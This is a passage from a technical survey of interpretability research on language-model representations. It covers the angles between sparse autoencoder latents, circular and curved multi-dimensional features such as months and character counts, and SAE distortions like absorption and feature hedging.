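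UMAP plots are hard to compare with a null. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea quantitatively, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They used only these co-occurrence counts to sort the latents into groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third lobe separated the English text into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers.

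They then used two tests to check whether the lobes matched the geometry. First, they clustered the latents again using only the cosines between their directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy on held-out latents was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

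These tests show that latents active in the same passages tend to point in similar directions. The very large numbers indicate confidence that the link exists rather than its strength, because even a weak link can be many standard deviations from zero in a dictionary this size. Both nulls also destroy all structure at once, so the tests cannot distinguish fine-grained neighbourhoods from a broad division between code and prose. In a more detailed check in the same paper, pairs of latents with higher cosines were more likely to be active together, and this effect was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

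Li and colleagues also measured the overall shape of the set of directions. The eigenvalues of the directions' covariance matrix fell off as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. If the directions were spread equally, the eigenvalues would be nearly equal. The slope was much steeper for the SAE directions than for the activations, so some of the shape may come from the SAE.

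Even the steepest slope, −0.47, is too shallow to explain close neighbours. If it held across all 2,304 dimensions, random vectors with the resulting covariance would have a typical cosine of about 0.029, compared with 0.021 for uniformly random directions.

If a model represents "the capital of" by adding a fixed vector, the vector from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the one from Switzerland to Bern. Li and colleagues searched the SAE directions for such parallelograms and found mostly noise. They had better results with activations from the model's early layers after removing directions unrelated to meaning, such as one for word length. To remove them, they used linear discriminant analysis, which uses group labels to find a projection that separates the groups. Some improvement would therefore be likely even for arbitrary groups, and running the method on shuffled word pairs would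 show how much.

### How the cosines depend on the dictionary

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the cosine between two latents' decoder directions can differ completely from how often the latents are active together, even when reconstruction is perfect. For instance, an SAE could use one latent for French prose and another for French poetry, both with the same direction. Their cosine would be 1, although they would never be active together. An SAE could also represent a single feature with two perpendicular latents that are always active together with equal values, if the feature's direction is halfway between theirs.

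Latents with similar decoder directions often have similar activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87 percent of the variance in activation similarity. Many latents in the larger SAE had a near-copy in the smaller one, with cosines as high as 0.99, but 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match. For one of these, the nearest latents had a cosine of about 0.3, compared with about 0.11 for random directions, so a latent without a close match can still be more similar to others than chance would predict.

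Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked at how close each latent is to its nearest neighbour in the same SAE. They were concerned that an SAE might use many latents to represent one feature that varies along a curve, in which case neighbouring latents would have cosines close to 1. The distributions of nearest-neighbour cosines differed somewhat between SAEs trained on language models and vision models. They could not tell whether SAEs waste latents this way in practice, because nobody knows how often a model's features occur or what shapes they form.

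Near-copies may be more common among the most important latents. Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were more redundant, with near-identical decoder directions. A median over all latents could miss this redundancy.

The angles measured between the same concepts can depend on an SAE's settings. For each of two SAEs trained on Gemini, Peng and colleagues selected the latent that best detected each word beginning ("a", "ab", "ac" and so on), which gave 22 different directions. The median cosine between these directions was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008, or nearly orthogonal, in the one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many latents active at once, so either difference could explain the lower cosine.

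The number of active latents can affect the angles between decoder directions even when dictionary size is fixed. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) varied this number in toy models with known features and measured the average absolute cosine between decoder directions. The average was lowest when the number of active latents equalled the true number of active features. With too many or too few, the SAE mixed correlated features into the same latents, and the features they shared made their decoder directions overlap.

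SAEs from different training runs do not fully agree either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between SAEs trained on an MLP layer's output in Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting weights. The average cosine between matched latents fell as the SAEs got larger or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. Statistics that stay similar across runs would therefore be better evidence about the model than any single pair of latents.

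Small cosines are especially hard to interpret because SAEs usually start with random, nearly orthogonal directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions (within 37 degrees), and these SAEs still performed strongly. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to start that close to any particular feature, so most of these latents could not have matched the model's features. Near-orthogonality between two unrelated latents may therefore be left over from their random starting directions. A cluster of related latents is harder to explain this way, because the starting directions do not depend on meaning.

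### Opposite pairs among frequent latents

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens, although SAEs are meant to find rare features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Many of these dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the team multiplied the cosine between two latents' encoder vectors by the cosine between their decoder directions, and took the highest product for each latent. If both cosines are near −1, the product is near 1. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9, and the same trend appeared in GPT-2, with a different type of SAE and at other layers. Near-identical latents would also score highly, but the team found no such pairs.

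An opposite pair here more likely represents one feature that can be positive or negative than two separate features sharing one dimension, as in the toy models of superposition. Suppose the activations always contain feature 1 of the running example, at values between −2 and 2. Most SAEs allow only nonnegative latent values, so they need one latent along w₁ for the positive values and another along −w₁ for the negative ones. Dorrell solved this one-dimensional case exactly and found that the best SAE uses one latent if the value is usually zero and two opposite latents if it usually isn't. The pairs disappear when an SAE allows negative latent values.

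The line that each pair describes does seem to be a property of the model. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, which was not the case when they removed the subspace of an equal number of other latents. The result held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Some of the dense latents also had clear roles, such as tracking the position in a sentence or paragraph. The activations therefore contain signals that are present on most tokens, while the 180-degree angle comes from the SAE's restriction to non-negative values.

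### Meaning axes and human ratings

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured angles without an SAE and compared them with data from a survey in which 1,750 people had rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Each word received about 24 ratings on each scale, and the study used 32 of the scales. For each one, the researchers built an axis in the model's activation space by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "terrible". They also built a vector for each word by averaging the model's activations on four prompts about it.

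The main experiments used layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one. A word's position along an axis correlated with people's survey ratings of the word on the corresponding scale, with correlations from just over 0.3 to above 0.8. When people tended to rate the same words highly on two scales, the axes for those scales tended to have a high cosine similarity. Results for two Qwen models were similar.

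If all 32 axes were perpendicular and equally long, any three dimensions could account for at most 9.4 percent of their variance. The top three principal components accounted for more than 45 percent in the smaller Llama model and more than 33 percent in the larger one. A few high-variance directions in the activations could also produce such high percentages, but they would not explain why the cosines correlate with human ratings.

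The researchers then tested whether the angles affect behaviour. They asked the model whether it associated a word more with, say, "soft" or "hard", while adding a different axis to the activations at that word. Pushing "piano" toward "beautiful" could make the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects were larger for pairs of axes with higher cosines. They were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect of steering along the intended axis.

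This is strong evidence that the axes overlap in a meaningful way, but weaker evidence that the underlying feature directions do. Suppose a model stores "beautiful" and "good" at right angles, as b = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). The words in the beautiful–ugly pairs also differ somewhat in goodness, and those in the good–bad pairs differ somewhat in beauty. The averaged axes might then be b + 0.5·g and g + 0.5·b, which have a cosine of 0.8. Steering along the first would also make the model rate the word as better, as the experiment found. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by using the survey to choose pairs of opposites that people rate differently on one scale but similarly on the others, then checking whether the axes still overlap.

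### Whether a feature's position carries information

Li and colleagues mention that several researchers have speculated that SAE directions contain more structure than we would expect from a simple reading of superposition. On that reading, features overlap only because the model has too few dimensions to make them all orthogonal, so which features end up near each other should be arbitrary.

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, and one person gives another an accurate description in words of when each latent is active and how strongly. The second person assigns each latent a random direction, nearly orthogonal to the others, and builds a new activation space. The new space has the same features on the same inputs, but related features are no longer neighbours, and features that formed an ordered pattern, such as days of the week on a circle, are scattered. If later layers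 of the model use that arrangement, the description omits something important. Providing the decoder matrix as well would let the second person restore the arrangement, but it would not explain it.

Adding the correlations between feature values to the description would recover some of the structure, since correlated words can overlap in a way that helps reconstruction, as in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders. How much it would recover has to be measured. Adding every dot product between the directions would recover everything except an overall rotation, but the resulting table would be nearly as hard to understand as the decoder matrix.

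Li and colleagues' results and Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents both show that a latent is more related to its neighbours than to other latents. Lack of room alone would not produce these clusters. Superposition may still explain why unrelated features share dimensions.

It is less clear how often the arrangement inside a cluster matters. Engels and colleagues, who reported circles of days and months in 2024, looked for similar shapes by grouping SAE latents with high cosines. They inspected 500 groups from GPT-2 Small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Most showed no notable structure, and in Mistral only the days and months clearly stood out. This suggests that neat geometric patterns are rare, at least among groups found this way. But the researchers inspected flat plots, in which a circle is much easier to recognize than a shape that needs four or five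 dimensions. The search also doesn't contradict the finding that related latents cluster, because it only examined latents already grouped by their high cosines.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. Some copies had entirely random weights, while others kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. A control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the model's input had no consistent link to the text.

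The team scored latents by having a language model describe when each latent is active, then testing whether the description identified the right tokens. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The control with inconsistent token vectors scored near chance. Readable latents can therefore come from the text itself, since a random network still maps the same token to similar activations.

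The latents in trained networks also responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In random networks, the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

Heap and colleagues compared scores and token ranges, not angles, so their study tests the geometry only indirectly. In their explanation, if activations are sums of feature directions, multiplying them by a random matrix gives sums of new directions. A large random matrix with independent entries roughly preserves the cosines between vectors, with errors of about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. A random network that keeps its trained embeddings could therefore pass on clusters of related words already present in the embeddings. With fully random weights, different tokens would start out nearly orthogonal. Measuring nearest-neighbour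 cosines in both kinds of random network would show how much of the clustering comes from the embeddings, the later layers, and the text and SAE alone.

Until someone makes that comparison, the best-supported finding is that representations of related things overlap more than chance predicts. This overlap appears with and without SAEs, and it agrees with word use and human ratings, which don't depend on an SAE's settings. The sizes of the angles are much less certain, because changing the dictionary can reduce a clear overlap to almost nothing, and averaging over words can make perpendicular features appear to overlap.

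## Features that need more than one dimension

The cosine between two feature directions is informative only if each feature has a single direction, but some features fill a plane or trace a curve through several dimensions. Suppose a model represents the month as a point on a circle, with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart. The directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866) could then represent January and March. A text about January gives the activation vector w₁, whose dot product with w₂ is 0.5. This value reflects how close the two months are in the calendar, not interference from a second feature. The sum w₁ + w₂ has length 1.73 and points in the direction for February, so it doesn't represent "January and March".

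The angles between months are part of what the feature represents, and forcing them to 90 degrees would destroy it. Interference depends on the angles between the plane containing the months and the subspaces of other features. The angle between the two axes we use to describe the plane is arbitrary, because any two directions in the plane can serve as axes if they lie on different lines.

### When a feature cannot be reduced

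We could describe any plane as two one-dimensional features, so we need a test for when that description is wrong. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose one. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
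- The feature is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, and b is always zero in one of them.

The latitude and longitude of a place would meet the first condition, and dog breed, with a separate axis for each breed, would meet the second. A circle meets neither, because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for its vertical one, and no straight line contains a large share of the circle's points.

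Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the team scores how close they come with two indices. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and the separability index is its smallest value over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around one line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

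The definition also assumes orthogonality, because it allows rotations but not stretches. Suppose the features of the 60-degree pair are independent, always active, and equally likely to take any value between 1 and 2. No rotation can align both with perpendicular axes, so they count as one irreducible feature under the definition, even though they can be read separately without error using r₁ and r₂. If feature 2 is often absent, the pair becomes reducible, because every input without feature 2 lies along w₁.

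In their revised superposition hypothesis, Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of many irreducible features, with few active at once. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own low-dimensional subspace, and every direction in one subspace is nearly orthogonal to every direction in another. This extends the near-orthogonality assumption from single directions to subspaces.

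### Circles of days and months

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from each group alone, and applied PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months also formed circles. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score combining the two indices, so the score narrowed the search, but the researchers still had to look at plots. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured the feature's strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

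The team then tested whether models calculate with these circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can do arithmetic with it.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the starting day or month to a point on a circle. They then moved the activation to a different point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This shows that the circle carries enough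 information for the task, but the test could not detect other copies of that information because it averaged out the rest of the activation.

They repeated the weekday test at layer 8 of Mistral using the plane from the SAE latents, which they had found without the arithmetic prompts. The new answer led the old one by 2.01 in log-odds, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the prompts. At layer 6, the SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect. The SAE plane therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one set of prompts.

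### A curve that counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last break. When the researchers averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 percent of their variance. The curve spans several dimensions even though a linear probe, which reads a single direction, predicts the count with an R² of 0.985.

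The percentage alone is weak evidence of a six-dimensional feature, because six components would capture about 91 percent of the variance of a long random walk, by the formula in the section on PCA. The interventions are more convincing. Replacing the activation's position in this six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing the subspace increased the prediction loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

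Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line needs only one, but neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the vectors for large counts would have to be very long. Normalization would then squeeze them together, because rescaling every vector to the same length fits the whole line into an arc of less than 180 degrees. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, all the vectors can have similar lengths while neighbouring counts stay distinguishable.

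Bending the curve into so few dimensions produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Vectors for nearby counts have positive cosines, those for more distant counts have negative ones, and the cosines become positive again further out. The researchers reproduced this pattern without a language model by taking points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and keeping the five dimensions that best preserved their pairwise cosines. A negative cosine between the vectors for two counts therefore doesn't mean that the counts are opposites.

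The model also has a curve for the width of the previous line, which it stores at the line-break token. In the residual stream, vectors for matching counts and widths have cosines of at most about 0.25. The QK matrices of certain attention heads rotate one curve onto the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width at a cosine close to 1. These heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. With only one dimension, the attention score would be the product of two numbers, which keeps rising with the count instead of peaking near the limit. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two cases.

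Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Predicting line breaks with this boundary gave an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Orthogonality helps here but isn't necessary. If the two numbers ran along w₁ and w₂, reading along r₁ − r₂ would still give their difference, with noise 41 percent larger than at a right angle.

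*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how closely a base model's character counts follow a helix. The fit had an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts up to 300. Training the model to match an ideal helix raised the R² for the shorter range to 0.93. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaking raised it only to 0.73 but led to a smaller line-breaking error than the helix training did (4.6 characters compared with 7.3), so a closer fit to a helix doesn't always improve performance.

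### Detectors and readable values

A circle can appear in a network for two different reasons, which Prieto and colleagues separate by distinguishing presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature lets a linear classifier detect whether a property, such as the word "December", is present. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Two value-coding features for the cosine and sine of the same angle trace a circle when plotted against each other, even without superposition.

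They tested value coding in two small networks. One learned which of eight compass directions leads from one of the 1,000 most populous US cities to another. The other learned addition modulo 113, where the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Each pair of inputs appeared only once across the training and validation data, so correlations between inputs could not explain the geometry. On the map task, linear probes predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. On the addition task, the researchers used the sine and cosine directions of the frequencies the network relied on.

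They then either kept only the value-coding subspace, replacing more than 90 percent of the embedding dimensions with their averages, or removed that subspace and kept the rest.

| Condition | Map accuracy | Modular addition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding subspace removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Random guessing would score 12.5 percent on the map task if the eight directions were equally common, and 0.9 percent on addition. The networks therefore do most of their computation with these few numbers.

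Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the arrangement of the features matches how often they occur together. The two matched for the months in their bag-of-words network, and they interpret the months as presence-coding features in superposition. A circle without such correlations suggests value coding.

The test is less decisive for language models, because months co-occur in a cycle in ordinary text, and a circle could both match those correlations and support calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circles but can do almost none of the arithmetic, so its circles could come from co-occurrence alone. In Mistral and Llama, the interventions show that later layers use the position on the circle as a value, however the circle first arose.

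Value coding also conflicts with one assumption of the linear representation hypothesis, that a feature's value measures its strength. Under this assumption, doubling the vector should mean more of the same feature, but doubling a vector that encodes a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle.

### Directions that can be read but do not add up

Activations are not always sums of feature directions, even when every feature is a single number that a dot product can recover.

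Suppose a model represents each of 1,000 animals as a direction in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others use the size direction, which might also apply to houses. The model then uses 1,050 features in this subspace, 1,000 for animals and 50 for attributes. A dot product can recover each feature approximately, because a typical animal direction has a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14, with any other animal or attribute direction.

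A two-dimensional version shows why the directions don't add up. Let size be (1, 0), furriness be (0, 1), and "bear" be w₂ = (0.5, 0.866). When a text mentions a bear, the activation vector is w₂. The dot products are 1 for "bear", 0.5 for size and 0.866 for furriness, and later layers may use all three. Multiplying each value by its direction and adding the results gives

1·(0.5, 0.866) + 0.5·(1, 0) + 0.866·(0, 1) = (1, 1.732),

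which is twice the activation vector. Halving all three values would fix the sum, but they would no longer be the values that later layers read.

We can describe the activations in terms of animals or attributes, but each choice makes part of the computation hard to follow. A circuit that reads size has up to 1,000 connections if we use animals, and a lookup for elephants has 50 if we use attributes.

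The attributes could reasonably be considered the real units, since an elephant here is just a set of attributes. The model couldn't freely combine "elephant" with unusual attributes, as it could if elephants had their own direction. But the model still has circuits that respond to the elephant combination. Whether that combination counts as a feature depends partly on whether "feature" means an independent part of the activations or anything that later layers read. This thought experiment isn't evidence of how common such overlaps are, but it shows that perfect reconstruction isn't enough to determine which description matches the model's computation.

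### What PCA and SAEs return

PCA finds the right plane when activations vary only along a circle. If the points are evenly spaced, the variance is equal in every direction in that plane, so the two axes are arbitrary. For the animals, PCA can find the 50-dimensional subspace but can't return 1,000 separate animal directions, and its axes may not match the attributes. The researcher also has to choose inputs that isolate the feature, because other features vary too in ordinary text.

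An SAE with enough latents would tend to learn one latent per animal rather than one per attribute, since a single animal latent can describe an input that might need 50 attributes. The number of latents needed to represent a circle depends on how many can be active together. If only one can be active, N evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to sin(180°/N) times the radius. With 12 directions, the error is up to 26 percent of the radius, and reducing it to 1 percent takes 315 directions.

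Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature fills part of a D-dimensional subspace and only k < D latents can be active, the number of directions needed for relative error ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((D−k)/k). When k is at least D, D directions are enough, or D + 1 if latent values can't be negative. But they show that the L1 loss favours adding more directions within the subspace even when the SAE can already reconstruct the feature exactly, though this second proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

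Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how SAEs cover known shapes. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and added a few at a time to make each input. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and different limits on how many could be active. Three patterns appeared:

- Shattering: with few active latents, different latents cover different parts of a shape.
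- Compact capture: with about four active, the same small group covers the whole shape, and its values act as coordinates.
- Dilution: with more active, many partly redundant latents share the work.

The team trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. When the shape represented calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit and became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the interpretability company where much of the team works, gives temperature as another example. A latent labeled "cold weather" is active at one end of the curve, and one labeled "extreme heat" is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the model has a temperature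 scale.

Cosine similarity may not show which latents belong together, since latents that capture a plane compactly can be orthogonal. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to group latents from the shapes for colours, days and temperature. Cosines between decoder directions failed to separate the three shapes. The two measures that worked best were based on which latents are active together, and one of them also detects latents that tend not to be active at the same time. The comparison used only three latents per shape, but it suggests one reason why a search based on cosines, like that of Engels and colleagues, might miss many multi-dimensional features.

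### Searching for subspaces instead of directions

Another approach makes subspaces the basic units. Huang and Hahn do this without labels by learning a rotation and cutting the rotated coordinates into blocks. Training minimizes the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within every block. If a block contains one group of mutually exclusive features, its points lie on a few lines and have close neighbours. Mixing coordinates from two groups spreads the points out. The method starts with small blocks and merges any pair that still shares too much information.

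They evaluated the blocks in GPT-2 Small on five pieces of information that earlier research had located, such as the previous token. They swapped one block at a time between inputs and measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single block. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clustered SAE latents, at most 0.38 for PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation. These averages include scores adjusted for block size and variance. On the unadjusted scores, the SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests. The 0.71 also comes from the best settings tried, which favours the new method.

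The method requires orthogonal blocks, so it cannot cleanly separate two groups whose subspaces meet at 60 degrees. In language models, its smallest starting blocks had 32 dimensions, which is too many to isolate a circle representing the weekdays.

Block-sparse methods drop the requirement that different subspaces be orthogonal. They group an SAE's directions into blocks and limit how many blocks can be active, but let the values within an active block vary freely. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions, one of which makes the directions within each block orthogonal. This constraint adds no assumption about the network, because every subspace has perpendicular axes, and rotating them within the subspace changes neither the reconstruction nor which blocks are active.

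On synthetic mixtures of shapes, all three block-sparse methods recovered individual shapes with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. These methods assume the kind of model that generated the data, so some advantage was likely. In DINOv3, an image model whose true features nobody knows, Fel and colleagues found that most recovered concepts had two to four dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi applied a similar method to language models, using 4,096 six-dimensional blocks for GPT-2. They selected units that detected a family of words, such as weekdays, and predicted the specific word from the units' values. One block averaged 86 percent accuracy, compared with 69 percent for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. In Mistral, a single block contained the full circle of months. Removing its subspace cut the probability of month names from 86 to 41 percent, while removing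 a random subspace had no effect.

The blocks reconstructed GPT-2's activations slightly less accurately than ordinary SAEs, and short descriptions predicted the blocks' activity less well. One block responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in a different region, so a block can also combine several features.

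## What sparse autoencoders distort, and what orthogonality penalties change

An SAE can misrepresent a network even when every feature has a single direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and the dictionary that does this best isn't always made of the network's own feature directions. Researchers have documented four such distortions, called splitting, absorption, composition and hedging, which also change the angles between decoder directions. Some have responded by adding an orthogonality penalty to training.

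### Splitting

In splitting, an SAE represents one feature with several latents. Suppose a network stores "starts with L", "uppercase" and "lowercase" along perpendicular unit vectors p, u and v. The token "Lake" gives p + u, and "lake" gives p + v. With one latent per feature, each token activates two latents, and the L1 penalty is 2. With one latent along p + u and another along p + v, each token activates only one, and the penalty is 1.41, the length of the vector. Both dictionaries reconstruct the tokens exactly, so the second has the lower training loss. Its two latents share p and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which puts them 60 degrees apart even though the network's features are perpendicular.

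*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found this split in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". To count splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the best k latents for each letter and checked whether adding one more latent raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. They did not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and a researcher may prefer the finer division.

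### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to represent a general feature but stays off on some inputs where a more specific latent is active. This happens when one feature implies another, as "is the word *short*" implies "starts with S".

Let f₁ be the direction of the general feature and f₂ that of the specific one, both of length one and perpendicular. The possible inputs are f₁ and f₁ + f₂. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with these weights, where δ is between 0 and 1:

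| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Latent 2 | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When the input is f₁ + f₂, latent 1 has value 1 − δ and latent 2 has value 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the L1 penalty is 2 − δ, so training pushes δ toward 1. At δ = 1, latent 1 is zero whenever the specific feature is present. The proof allows the second decoder direction to be longer than 1. With the usual constraint that decoder directions have length 1, the penalty still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

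With full absorption, the decoder directions w₁ and w₁ + w₂ are 45 degrees apart instead of 90. For the 60-degree pair, they would be 30 degrees apart.

Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model where the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent stayed on but dropped from 1 to about 0.2 when the specific feature was present. When the specific feature appeared alone 5 percent of the time, the latent dropped only to 0.67.

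In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. The damage disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along a "starts with S" probe. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the first-letter information in place of the "starts with S" latent.

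The problem was hard to detect from the angles. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active. If the two latents share only the probe's direction, the cosine between them would be about 0.07.

The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where one latent takes over completely, so it probably underestimates the problem.

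We can't always tell from the activations whether absorption has occurred. If a network has perpendicular features f₁ and f₂, and f₂ never appears without f₁, it produces activations at f₁ and f₁ + f₂. If the strengths are fixed, a network with two mutually exclusive features 45 degrees apart produces the same activations, and the absorbed dictionary is correct for that network. We can distinguish the two cases only by looking at what later layers do, as the experiment on "short" did, or by finding inputs where the strengths vary independently.

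### Composition

In composition, a sparse autoencoder learns a joint latent for inputs where two features occur together, even though each can occur alone. Dorrell showed why the L1 penalty favors such latents when the dictionary is large enough to include them. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, a "red square" latent lies 45 degrees from each.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues looked for compositions by training a "meta-SAE", an SAE that learns to reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions. The meta-SAE reconstructed many of them as combinations of other directions, which often resembled latents from a smaller SAE trained on the same model. Chanin and colleagues cite an "Einstein" latent that a meta-SAE broke down into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

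A decomposition like this shows that the latent can be split into smaller units, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the latent or its parts. The model may have circuits that respond to Einstein specifically, just as it could have circuits for elephants as well as for size.

### Hedging

Hedging can occur instead when an SAE has too few latents to represent every feature and reduces its reconstruction error by mixing part of a missing feature into a latent for a correlated one. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features of strength one. Feature 1 was present on a quarter of inputs, and they varied how feature 2 depended on it.

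Suppose the latent is 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The decoder direction that minimizes squared error is then the average activation when the latent is on minus the average when it is off. This is the difference of class means from the section on probing, and it equals f₁ + c·f₂, where c is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present minus its probability when feature 1 is absent.

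| Feature 2 present with feature 1 | Feature 2 present without feature 1 | Predicted c | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Some of feature 2, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A negative amount of feature 2 |

The mixture in the second row is slightly stronger than predicted because the encoder mixed in feature 2 as well. A higher L1 penalty removed the hedging only in the third row, where a mixed latent also switches on when feature 2 appears alone. So the sparsity penalty sometimes prevents hedging and doesn't reward it. With two latents, the SAE learned the correct features in the third and fourth rows.

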